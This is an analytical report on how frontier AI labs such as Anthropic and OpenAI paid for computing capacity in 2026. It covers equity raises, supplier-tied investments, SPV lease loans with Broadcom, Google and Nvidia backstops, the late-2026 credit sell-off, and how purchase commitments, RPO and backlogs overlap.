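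Amazon's other $35 billion looked like the least certain part. OpenAI would get it only after going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). The Information had described the milestone as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs at a human level. Yet Amazon had paid in full by July 31, while OpenAI was still private. Amazon did not explain why, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026). It may have waived or renegotiated the condition. Counting only the unconditional $15 billion would have underestimated Amazon's investment, but the published terms gave no way to predict when the rest would arrive.

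SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI raises $110B at $730B valuation, expands AWS and Nvidia partnerships* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed to $100 billion of extra spending on Amazon's cloud, which averages $12.5 billion a year over eight years. Amazon's $50 billion arrived within about six months, so in the meantime OpenAI could use it to pay Microsoft, Oracle or its own staff. The commitment restricts what OpenAI buys over those eight years much more than how it uses Amazon's cash.

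OpenAI expects to spend around $750 billion on computing power through 2030, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The round's full $122 billion covers about a sixth of that.

### Anthropic's unspent cash

Anthropic's prospectus has the clearest evidence on whether a lack of money was holding a lab back. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 30, 2026, and still had $112.4 billion of it in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to a passage quoted in the newsletter thezvi. Only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves among non-bank companies, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). At the same time, Anthropic said it was working in "a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO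 filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

One explanation is that much of the money had only just arrived. Anthropic had about $20 billion in cash, apparently at the end of 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026). That is a weak source, a repost about a leaked draft of the prospectus. In the first half of 2026 the business itself brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used. Investors must have supplied roughly the rest:

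131.7 − 20 − 3.9 ≈ $108 billion

By this estimate, about three-quarters of all the capital Anthropic had ever raised arrived within six months. That would leave about $33 billion raised by the end of 2025, which is plausible because the rounds through September 2025 total at least $25 billion, and Nvidia and Microsoft had promised more in November. The Series H was half of the June balance, and Anthropic had announced it 33 days earlier.

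The dates explain June fairly well but not September, when Anthropic still had about $132 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Over those three months it took in about $17 billion of revenue and made an operating loss of $567 million, after a $2 billion non-cash charge. Customers' payments covered the running costs, including compute, and the investors' money went unspent.

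The better explanation for September is that most payments are due when capacity is delivered. Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead. Its purchase commitments and leases had reached $900.9 billion by the November filing, but only $70.7 billion was due in the year to September 2027, as Observer reported. The cash would cover nearly two years of payments at that rate, even without revenue. An investment-grade portfolio manager quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) said the company had "very strong liquidity and extraordinary future obligations".

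Cash can also reassure suppliers and landlords signing contracts for five or ten years. There is some direct evidence of this in Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*, which reports that Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026. Companies normally report restricted cash separately, though, so most of the $112.4 billion was probably free to spend. Signed leases that had not yet begun also rose from about $50 billion to $321 billion between December and June, as the cash accumulated. But revenue was rising fast too, and some of the largest deals came before the $65 billion Series H. Anthropic made its financing agreement with Broadcom in March, and its payment commitments to Google and Amazon started in April and May. The February round may have reassured these suppliers, or they may have known that another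 was coming.

Money doesn't seem to have been the limit in the middle of 2026. When demand outran its capacity in the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, and it could have paid for much more. It didn't buy more either because sellers had little left to offer at short notice or because the price was too high for the extra customers to be worth serving. Capacity available that quickly must have been already running or nearly ready, so Anthropic was probably outbidding other users more than adding to the world's supply.

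Money may still have been the limit a year earlier. With a lead time of 12 to 18 months, Anthropic would have booked its compute for the summer of 2026 between January and September 2025. It raised $3.5 billion in those months, then $13 billion right at the end. Its revenue for the whole year was only $4.6 billion. A much larger raise in early 2025 might well have given it more compute in the summer of 2026. Chief executive Dario Amodei has given a different reason for restraint, the danger of buying too much. If growth came a year late, he told a podcast in early 2026, "then you go bankrupt". The two reasons are hard to separate because a lab with more cash can survive a larger mistake.

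The same figures give a rough idea of what the Series H changed. Without it, Anthropic would have had about $67 billion at the end of June. At third-quarter rates, revenue minus non-compute costs would add about $37 billion a year. The total, $104 billion, is well above the $70.7 billion due by September 2027. Anthropic could therefore probably have paid for the compute it will receive in that period without the Series H, its largest private round. The round may have mattered for contracts signed afterwards, such as the one with Lambda. At Anthropic's usual lead times, those contracts would add capacity from around mid-2027.

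### Money with an order attached

Tied capital works differently because the investor is also a seller. Broadcom, which develops TPUs with Google, has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion through convertible notes, which can be turned into shares. The notes could finance about a third of the $125.2 billion that Anthropic has committed to a five-year lease of TPU capacity.

Once the equipment arrives, Anthropic owes rent on it every quarter. It can cover eligible payments by issuing notes to Broadcom, on which it then owes interest, normally at 9%. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, the rate rises to 13%, and the notes may convert into shares at 85% of the market price. At that discount, $42 billion of notes would become shares worth about $49 billion, at the expense of the other shareholders. Certain defaults could also make much of the remaining rent due immediately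 while limiting Anthropic's use of the notes, so this financing would be hardest to get when Anthropic most needed cash.

Anthropic did not expect to issue any of these notes before its public offering, so they contributed nothing to the June balance. Broadcom, Google and Amazon had agreed to provide up to $77 billion through the notes, with $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Google and AMD tie part of their funding to lease obligations or to getting their equipment into operation. Such money can't pay for a data center before it exists, but it can make a lab more willing to order one, because the lab knows it will have help with the rent once the machines are in place.

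Nvidia and OpenAI started with a similar arrangement. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that Nvidia "intends to invest up to $100 billion" as OpenAI deployed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, starting in the second half of 2026. This was an intention rather than a commitment, so it would have been a mistake to count on the $100 billion in a forecast of OpenAI's funding. The plan amounted to $10 billion per gigawatt, between a quarter and a third of what Epoch AI estimates a gigawatt costs to build, and a delay in construction would also have delayed the money. In the 2026 round Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of shares, alongside 5 gigawatts of capacity, and The Information reported that it would pay in instalments over the year. That sum is much smaller, but apparently the payments don't depend on when the systems are deployed.

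### The charge that the money is circular

Critics call these arrangements circular because a supplier puts cash into a lab and then gets it back as revenue. S&P Global argues that such deals inflate the earnings of the technology giants and concentrate risk in a small network of companies. Suppose a chip company invests $30 billion in a lab that buys $100 billion of its chips. The chip company reports $100 billion of sales, but $30 billion of that is its own money, which it exchanged for shares in the lab. If those shares become worthless, it has in effect sold its chips at a 30% discount.

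The actual proportions are close to those in this example. The table compares what each supplier has invested or offered with what the lab has agreed or expects to buy.

| Supplier and lab | Supplier's money | Lab's purchases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and OpenAI | $50 billion | $138 billion of cloud services | 36% |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Up to $33 billion | $110 billion through 2036 | 30% |
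| Google and Anthropic | Up to $43 billion | $114.5 billion through 2033 | 38% |
| Broadcom and Anthropic | Up to $42 billion | $125.2 billion lease | 34% |
| AMD and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | More than $20 billion | Under 25% |

These shares favor the critics' argument, since Amazon and Google made some of their investments years before the purchases. Even so, at least 60% of each bill has to come from customers, other investors or lenders. A supplier's money can get a contract signed and support a lab through a bad year or two, but it can't sustain the arrangement if the lab doesn't attract customers.

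The usual reply to the charge is that the money pays for real equipment. That is true, and the equipment runs just as fast whoever paid for it. Anthropic's leased TPU systems and the buildings for them are one example. According to Epoch AI, lenders assembled much of that financing early in 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

Most critics, though, doubt that the labs will earn enough to pay for all this equipment, and pointing out that the equipment exists doesn't settle that. Robert Leitao of the bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the financing amounts to "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies". Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, has said that suppliers' guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating the risk elsewhere in the financial system.

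A chip supplier's investment in a lab, like any other raise, may only change which buyers get the chips. It can also change which supplier's chips the lab uses, and it makes the supplier's order book a less reliable sign of demand, because the supplier has helped pay for some of the orders.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Broadcom's double role as supplier and financier creates potential conflicts of interest, which might affect Anthropic's access to computing power. It also warns that its cloud suppliers, which build competing models, might put their own compute needs first. The partners mostly hold non-voting stock, so they have little formal control as shareholders, and their influence comes from the supply contracts.

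### Young labs with money and little compute

Some labs have raised large sums without any visible move into large-scale compute. AMI Labs, a research startup, raised a $1.03 billion seed round in March 2026. By mid-October it had disclosed no dedicated compute contract of a stated size, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. It relies mainly on the neocloud Nebius and could be renting a fair amount there without announcing it, so the lack of a disclosed contract is only modest evidence that it uses little compute.

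Other young labs have signed such deals. Thinking Machines Lab and Nvidia agreed in March 2026 to deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation systems, starting in early 2027. Ineffable Intelligence chose Google Cloud in June for what it described as one of the largest clusters of its type. Safe Superintelligence announced a partnership with Nvidia in July.

The size of a seed round is a poor predictor of which of these paths a lab will take. By Epoch AI's estimates, a one-gigawatt data center costs $8.5 billion a year, so AMI Labs' entire round would pay for about six weeks. A young lab that signs for a gigawatt is counting on later raises, future revenue, or help from the supplier. A lab that signs no such contract may just be spending its first year hiring researchers and testing ideas on a few thousand rented chips. Even with more money, it might not order a data center until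 it has a model worth training at that scale.

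## Borrowing against a lab's promise to pay

A lab can have a data center built without paying for it up front if lenders trust it to pay rent for long enough. Lenders supplied most of the money for Anthropic's new TPU systems and the buildings that house them, while most of Anthropic's own cash remained unspent. Its capital raises may still have mattered if they made those lenders more willing to lend.

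### From a signature to running chips

The steps are much the same for chips and for buildings:

1. The lab signs a lease for several years that it can't easily cancel.
2. An investment firm or site developer sets up a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists only for this transaction.
3. The SPV borrows from insurers, banks and private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies.
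4. The SPV buys the chips, or pays contractors to put up the building, and remains the owner.
5. The lab starts paying rent on delivery, and the SPV uses the rent to pay interest and repay the loan.
6. If the rent stops, the lenders can sell or re-let the chips or building, which are their collateral.

A loan backed by a lab's lease payments is riskier if the lab can cancel the lease. Anthropic and Broadcom can't cancel their chip leases unless one of them defaults, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Anthropic can leave most of its agreements with xAI on 90 days' notice, so those agreements would be poor security for a loan.

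Because the SPV owns the hardware, the debt is on the SPV's books rather than Anthropic's, as Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* points out. Anthropic still owes the rent. Lenders have only a few years of accounts to judge a lab by, so they usually want a backstop, which is a stronger company's promise to cover part of their loss if the lab stops paying.

### The loans for Anthropic's chips

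The SPV that owns Anthropic's first leased TPU systems borrowed $34.5 billion in three parts, or tranches, which Epoch AI sets out.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Repaid | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | Treasury yield plus 1 point | First | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | First | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If the full $34.5 billion is outstanding and the racks sell for $15 billion, the A1 and A2 investors get that $15 billion, Broadcom pays them the other $15 billion they are owed, and the B investors get nothing. If the racks sell for $32 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the B investors recover $2 billion. Broadcom's liability is capped at $29 billion, so the A1 and A2 investors would lose money only if the racks sold for less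 than $1 billion. In practice, the exposure should stay below these figures because the lenders pay out in stages and Anthropic will have repaid part of the debt before the last racks arrive.

A2 investors accept 2.75 percentage points less interest than B investors in return for two protections, Broadcom's promise and first claim on the money. First claim is worth something even without Broadcom, so the promise accounts for only part of the gap. Epoch AI therefore treats 2.75 points as an upper bound on the promise's value to investors. On $24 billion, that upper bound is $660 million a year.

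But the backstop may have helped the deal more than this bound suggests. Investors bought $4.5 billion of unbacked debt at 8.5%, and nobody knows what rate they would have wanted if all $34.5 billion had been unbacked, or whether they would have lent that much. During negotiations, Semafor reported rates of 4.75% to 5% for the backed debt and 8.75% to 9% for the rest. The backed debt ended up costing more than that and the unbacked debt slightly less. The backed debt may have cost more because $30 billion was a lot of Broadcom-backed debt to place at once. Apollo and Blackstone, the investment firms that led the deal, sold roughly half of the total to other investors, according to Communications Today.

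### The loans for the buildings

Five project companies borrowed separately to build the data centers that Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic. The last column below shows each site's debt divided by its capacity.

| Site | Developer | IT capacity | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
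| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |

The loans average $10.6 million per megawatt, close to the $12 million that Epoch AI's cost model gives for the building, land and utility works. At three sites, the developers probably had to fund a sizable part of the cost themselves. At the other two, the loans may cover nearly everything, or construction may cost more.

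Google supports the rent at these sites, on terms that vary by site. At Lake Mariner, it can pay rent Fluidstack has missed and take over the ten-year lease, or make a payment toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. Its support starts only when each lease begins, so until then the lenders rely on TeraWulf's commitment to finish the buildings. They charge 7.75%, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the risk of delay.

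Each developer already had a site, valuable mostly for its power connection and permits. By renting from several developers, Anthropic and Fluidstack could have all five sites built at once instead of waiting for one company to build them in turn. This is the clearest way borrowed money could speed up the buildout, because the developers already had the scarce power connections and permits and lacked mainly the cash to build. Lenders have kept financing such sites. *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (Dina, 2026) describes a $16 billion package for a 2,900-acre Texas campus, with Google again backing the senior debt.

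### The $63 billion deal

On October 26, 2026, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for another SPV to buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Deliveries should begin in 2027. About $43.5 billion of the financing is senior debt, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026).

Broadcom's promise this time is to cover the shortfall, up to about $43 billion, if Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, according to UA.News. With $60 billion outstanding, the guaranteed level is $43.5 billion, so Broadcom would pay $13.5 billion if the equipment sold for $30 billion and nothing if it sold for $50 billion.

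About $18 billion of the debt has no such guarantee, and Blackstone was to fund half of that, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). That is four times the unguaranteed amount in June, and roughly 30% of the total, up from 13%. Lenders were therefore willing to take much more direct risk on Anthropic than a few months earlier, even in a worse market.

Broadcom spent almost two months seeking commitments from the banks. To win them over, its chief executive, Hock Tan, had to accept higher interest rates and explain the company's guarantees more clearly. The banks can't pass on all of the risk yet. They plan to sell about $22 billion of the debt as investment-grade bonds, but only after the chips arrive, later in 2027. They have promised to limit the borrower's interest rate, so if market rates rise before the sale, they may have to sell at a loss. Banks also have less room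 to finance other data centers while they hold the loans.

### Loans secured on GPUs

Neoclouds borrow in a similar way, with GPUs as collateral and a customer's contract as the source of repayment. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, explain how lenders size these loans. They want the project's cash each year to be at least 1.3 times what it owes in interest and repayments. With equal yearly payments, the largest loan is

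L = (C ÷ 1.3) × [1 − (1 + r)^−n] ÷ r

where C is the yearly cash after running costs, r the interest rate and n the number of years. Take a $1 billion cluster that brings in $240 million a year for five years. At 5.9% interest the owner can borrow about $780 million, and at 10% about $700 million. These amounts fall in the range that Nishball and colleagues give for real loans, 70% to 80% of the equipment's value. The higher rate costs more each year and also raises the owner's share from $220 million to $300 million, so the owner needs over a third more equity for the same cluster.

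CoreWeave has paid those two rates with and without backing from a strong company. It borrowed at 5.9% on part of an $8.5 billion loan that Meta backed, and at about 10% on unsecured bonds. In the model that Nishball and colleagues use, raising the interest rate from 5.6% to 10% cuts a neocloud's pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%.

Most neoclouds can only borrow on good terms if a hyperscaler signs a contract for about five years, which leaves little capacity for smaller customers who want a year or less. Nvidia has started to fill this gap by promising to rent the GPUs itself, at a low price agreed in advance, if no one else will. The promise typically lasts six years, and in return Nvidia takes a share of any rent above its guaranteed price. In one example, a neocloud charges $6.75 per GPU-hour, Nvidia guarantees $3.68, and Nvidia takes 40% of the difference, or $1.23. If the neocloud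 received only the guaranteed price, it would make roughly no profit but could still repay its lenders.

### Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus

Nvidia's largest guarantee shrank substantially before anyone signed it. In July 2026, Nvidia was in talks to back $250 billion of OpenAI's lease and construction costs at a 10-gigawatt campus in southern Ohio, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026). Nvidia was also considering financing $350 billion of chip purchases. Its shares fell 5% after the Wall Street Journal reported the guarantee talks.

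On August 17 Nvidia disclosed a signed agreement, capped at $105 billion, for the first 4.25 gigawatts (Avcioglu, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*). Nvidia has the option to support another 3.8 gigawatts. The total is about 8 gigawatts, and cooling and losses probably account for the difference from the advertised 10.

This is a residual value guarantee, which covers the value of the buildings but not OpenAI's rent. If OpenAI left, the developer, SB Energy, would first look for another tenant at the same rent and then try to sell, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*. Nvidia would pay only any remaining shortfall, and OpenAI would have to reimburse it. Nvidia would pay mainly if OpenAI were insolvent, so the promise of reimbursement is probably worth little. The guarantee can last 20 years, but it ends early if OpenAI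 earns a satisfactory credit rating.

The guarantee also takes effect only when a building is finished and its lease begins. Until then, whoever finances construction carries the risk of delay. The first capacity is due in 2028. Nvidia put $1.5 billion into SB Energy, which also planned to raise $5 billion to $7 billion by selling shares to the public.

A week before the Ohio filing, Nvidia announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to bring in more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia taps Wall Street for a half-trillion dollars* (2026) describes the money as financing for data centers, servers and chip factories. The figure is a target for money from other investors, who are to judge each project for themselves.

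Other supplier guarantees were still under discussion. Nvidia was in talks to back Nscale's construction of a 460-megawatt site for Anthropic in West Virginia, according to The News International's *Nvidia in talks to back Nscale's $45bn Anthropic deal*. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* mentions that AMD might do something similar for Anthropic.

| Arrangement | Amount | Last reported state |
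|---|---|---|
| Loans for Anthropic's first leased TPUs | $34.5 billion | Signed; paid out as racks arrive |
| Loans for the five Fluidstack sites | $15.2 billion | Signed |
| Loans for Anthropic's next Broadcom chips | $63 billion | Committed; deliveries from 2027 |
| Nvidia's guarantee for the first half of Ohio | Up to $105 billion | Signed; starts with the leases, from 2028 |
| Nvidia's support for the rest of Ohio | Not set | Nvidia's choice |
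| Nvidia's financing of OpenAI's chips | Up to $350 billion | Discussed |
| Nvidia's program with six financial firms | Over $500 billion | Partnerships announced; a target |
| Nvidia's guarantee for Nscale | Undisclosed | In talks |
| AMD's guarantee for Anthropic | Undisclosed | Reported as possible |

Anyone who added up the amounts in this table would get more than $1 trillion. Lenders have committed about $113 billion of it.

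### What shareholders' money adds

Lenders seldom finance a whole project and are most reluctant at the start. Nishball and colleagues describe a circular problem in which a neocloud needs equity to place deposits on equipment but must show investors a customer and a lender before it can raise that equity. A lab with plenty of cash can help the neocloud raise it because the lab is a more convincing customer.

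A lab's promise to pay can also help a developer borrow for early work. Developers often need money to level land, study the power supply and reserve gas turbines before a tenant has signed. The Information describes cost reimbursement agreements, in which a prospective tenant tells the developer to start buying and promises to cover the cost if the lease falls through. The developer can then borrow against that promise.

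The amounts are small. Applied Digital, a developer, agreed to cover its power supplier's early costs. The supplier had billed it $25 million by the end of March 2026 and signed a supply agreement the next month. Fermi America, which is building a complex in West Texas, had arranged a $150 million advance from a prospective tenant, but the tenant withdrew it when the two sides couldn't agree on a lease. An advance of that size is less than a quarter of one percent of Anthropic's Series H, so a lab could make many such promises and lose money on some of them. Because turbines and grid studies have long waiting lists, this early money may save more time per dollar than the billions spent later.

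Borrowing also let Anthropic start construction before its largest raise. At the end of 2025 it didn't have enough cash for both the buildings and the TPUs. By the end of June it could have bought both outright. If the building loans closed early in the year, they probably brought construction forward by a few months.

### Which came first, the loans or the revenue?

The argument for a raise is that a large cash reserve reassures lenders, as it can reassure suppliers and landlords. The timing of two deals is consistent with this. Apollo (2026) announced the $34.5 billion of chip loans, rounded to $35 billion, on June 9, 12 days after Anthropic announced its Series H. The October deal came on the day Anthropic publicly filed for its stock offering.

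Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to limit frontier compute in the near term. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI says lenders assembled much of the nearly $50 billion of debt in early 2026, before revenue jumped. If investors lent that much against expected growth, labs that have since grown several times larger should be able to borrow more.

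But the chip loans make up 69% of that debt, and Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by the time Apollo announced them. The parties had been working on the deal before then, so revenue can't fully explain it. Still, the claim that lenders came first fits the building loans better, and Google supported those. The lenders who relied on Anthropic itself lent $4.5 billion in June at 8.5%.

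The evidence that cash persuaded lenders is also mixed. Despite Anthropic's huge reserve, the banks held back that autumn until Broadcom improved its terms. Lenders have good reason not to rely on a lab's cash, because the lab can spend it on something else long before the last rent payment is due. Anthropic's growing revenue and approaching stock offering seem to explain the increase in unbacked lending between June and October better than its cash, which had barely changed. A raise probably gets a lab better terms, but so far large loans have also needed a guarantor.

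Nishball and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Epoch AI's a month earlier. They described data centers as the bottleneck in 2025 and chips in early 2026, and expected financing to become a main obstacle from mid-2026. Both analyses could be right, because Nishball and colleagues were mostly writing about neoclouds that serve smaller customers, while Epoch AI studied a leading lab backed by two rich suppliers. SemiAnalysis, which published the Nishball analysis, sells data and advice to lenders, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious.

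### One lab and a few guarantors

Anthropic is an unusual case because its annualized revenue grew more than fivefold in about five months and it buys enough TPUs that Broadcom and Google want to help it. A young lab with neither advantage would probably get much less help. OpenAI also won a supplier's backing for its Ohio lease, but it isn't a typical lab either.

The supply of guarantors is also limited. Broadcom's two guarantees could cost it up to about $72 billion, on top of the notes it has agreed to buy from Anthropic. Moody's regards Broadcom as one of the strongest technology companies but warned of greater risk if it made several such deals in a short time. Broadcom made the second deal less than five months after the first. The Broadcom platform behind the June loans is meant to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028 for Anthropic, OpenAI and others. At the price of the first gigawatt,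 that would require close to $700 billion.

Even a sound guarantor can run out of lenders. Tucker Roberts, an analyst at Citadel Securities, told Bloomberg that it may become hard to find buyers who will take more risk on the same few companies. Insurers and banks limit how much they lend to any one borrower or industry, whatever interest rate they are offered.

The risks are also linked, because Anthropic would be most likely to stop paying in a slump, when used accelerators would be cheap and Broadcom's own sales would be falling. A TPU could be especially hard to re-let because fewer customers can use one than can use an Nvidia GPU, as an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA has noted. The Bank for International Settlements has warned that losses could spread when banks lend both to the projects and to the investors who hold the projects' debt, according to SGGP's *Ngân hàng dè dặt với các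 khoản vay*. These dangers don't slow construction while lenders remain confident, but if one large lab defaulted, credit could become scarce for every project at once.

### The sell-off of late 2026

Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. Credit had begun to tighten earlier. In July, Meta paid 7.5% on $12.55 billion of bonds for a Texas data center, half a percentage point more than for a similar project shortly before. In September, Nebius gave up on a bond sale. By mid-October, Mills (2026) reported in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* that Wall Street seemed to be near its limit.

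Yields on the highest-rated data center bonds rose from under 5% at the start of the year to nearly 7%, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*. At least 18 riskier financings yielded 10% or more, and the neocloud Volta had to offer over 11% on a $5 billion loan. Yields on some CoreWeave bonds reached about 15%. AI was only part of the cause, because ten-year US Treasury yields had just risen more sharply than in any other quarter this century.

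For a lab, a higher interest rate matters less than a refusal to lend. Epoch AI estimates that the building and utility works for a one-gigawatt site cost $12 billion. Two extra percentage points of interest on that sum would add at most $240 million a year, less than 3% of the site's total annual cost. A lab that is turning away customers would pay that, but a neocloud with a fixed rent and a thin margin might not be able to. Several neoclouds had trouble borrowing at all.

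Companies that needed new shareholders also had trouble. Within about a week in October, the data center company Firmus, the Blackstone-backed property fund AirTrunk Reit and SB Energy pulled or paused their listings, according to The Business Times' *Market sell-off, rising rates test AI data centre deal boom*. SB Energy's decision could matter for Ohio because SB Energy lost a likely source of equity during the construction period, which Nvidia's guarantee doesn't cover.

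Other setbacks had little to do with the pace of building. The Business Times' *Blackstone's QTS is cutting AI debt sale by more than half* reports that QTS, a data center operator, cut a debt sale from $800 million to $300 million. QTS had wanted the money to replace bank loans, which it can keep. HSBC sold about $300 million of a loan for Project Jupiter, a 2.45-gigawatt campus in New Mexico, at roughly 85 cents on the dollar, according to The Straits Times' *HSBC offloads US$300m in troubled data centre loan at steep discount*. That trouble started with the project itself, because permits were late and Oracle had sent the developer a notice seeking to put off payments if the site was delayed.

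Large new financings continued through the same weeks. They included $63 billion for Anthropic's chips and a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup that replaced Nebius's failed bond. In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public in an offering larger than the whole October chip deal.

Building plans changed much less than prices. Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and still aimed to double that in 2027, according to Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion*, though the company warned that it might need more financing sooner than planned. Its compute chief, Tom Brown, had said in September that the shortages were in power and labor. Analysts told The Business Times that the sell-off wasn't disrupting investment. This is consistent with Epoch AI's view, but two months is a short test. Most projects nearing completion in late 2026 had arranged their financing earlier,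 so if other projects failed to get funding that autumn, the missing capacity would appear in 2027 or 2028.

That is most likely to happen at Nscale's West Virginia site. The company hasn't secured the money to build or equip the first building, and Anthropic can leave the $45 billion contract if financing isn't in place by a deadline. By Epoch AI's estimates, 460 megawatts would cost $14 billion to $17 billion, including chips. Anthropic could pay for that itself if it wanted the capacity badly enough, so if Nscale can't borrow, whether the site opens on time could depend on a lab's fundraising.

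## Chip orders and backlogs

Chips and the equipment around them are the largest cost in an AI data center, so hardware orders take much of the money that labs raise and lenders advance. Cloud companies had a combined backlog of more than $2 trillion by August 2026, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). That backlog covers buildings, electricity and ordinary cloud services as well as chips, and other companies report many of the same purchases under different names.

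### Five figures for one rack

A lab's purchase commitment is the amount it has contracted to pay for future computing capacity. Under a take-or-pay contract, it owes a minimum even if it leaves the machines idle. The cloud company includes the contract in its remaining performance obligations (RPO), which are contracted revenue it hasn't yet earned. RPO generally excludes any period in which the customer could cancel without a penalty. A single lab can account for a large part of a cloud company's RPO, as OpenAI does at Oracle.

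A server maker's backlog consists of orders it has received but not delivered. Companies have some freedom in what they include, and customers could cancel the $39 billion of orders that Supermicro announced in June. A chip company's order book is a similar figure, one step earlier in production. Supply commitments are the amount a chip company has promised to pay its own suppliers for memory, fabrication and packaging, and they can rise before any customer has placed an order.

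Suppose a lab agrees to rent one rack from a cloud company for five years, at $6 million including the building and electricity. The cloud company buys the rack from a server maker for $4 million. The server maker pays a chip company $3.3 million for the main components. The chip company spends a quarter of that on parts, roughly the same proportion as Nvidia.

| Figure | Who reports it | Amount for one rack | When it disappears |
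|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitment | Lab | $6 million | As the lab pays its rent |
| RPO | Cloud company | $6 million | As the cloud company provides the service |
| Backlog | Server maker | $4 million | When the rack ships |
| Order book | Chip company | $3.3 million | When the chips ship |
| Supply commitments | Chip company | $0.8 million | When the parts arrive |

The five figures add up to about $20 million for a rack that costs $4 million. Only the lab's $6 million comes from outside the chain, and it has to cover everything else. The figures also cover different periods. The supply commitment may be gone a year before the rack starts running, while some of the RPO remains until the end of the fifth year.

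Real purchases are harder to trace. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors found traces of Anthropic's orders in other companies' filings. The debt on its first leased TPUs, for example, is spread across the disclosures of four companies. A $6.8 billion contract with CoreWeave appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its regulatory filings. Anyone adding up the figures in these documents can count some purchases twice and miss others.

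Nvidia sells chips to the cloud companies and also rents computing capacity from them. Its commitments for cloud services and data center leases rose from $74 billion to $102 billion in the three months to October 2026, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026). The chips behind this capacity are real, and Nvidia uses much of it for its own research. But when Nvidia rents from a neocloud that buys its chips, the rental contract adds to the neocloud's RPO and the chip purchase adds to Nvidia's order book, even though no outside customer is involved.

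### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Those figures exclude equipment leases such as the ones for Broadcom's TPUs. The main contracts in its October prospectus were these:

| Supplier | Hardware | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
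| Broadcom | Leased Google TPUs | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases, some running since 2026 | Only after a default |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Google and other TPU providers | TPUs | $125–150 billion, estimated | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not stated; payment depends on delivery |
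| Amazon | Trainium and other chips | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after an unfixed breach |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | After an unfixed breach, or for capacity Microsoft doesn't deliver |
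| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | In limited cases, such as missed delivery |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | For $34.9 billion of it, if Lambda doesn't secure its building lease in time |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | Only after an unfixed breach |

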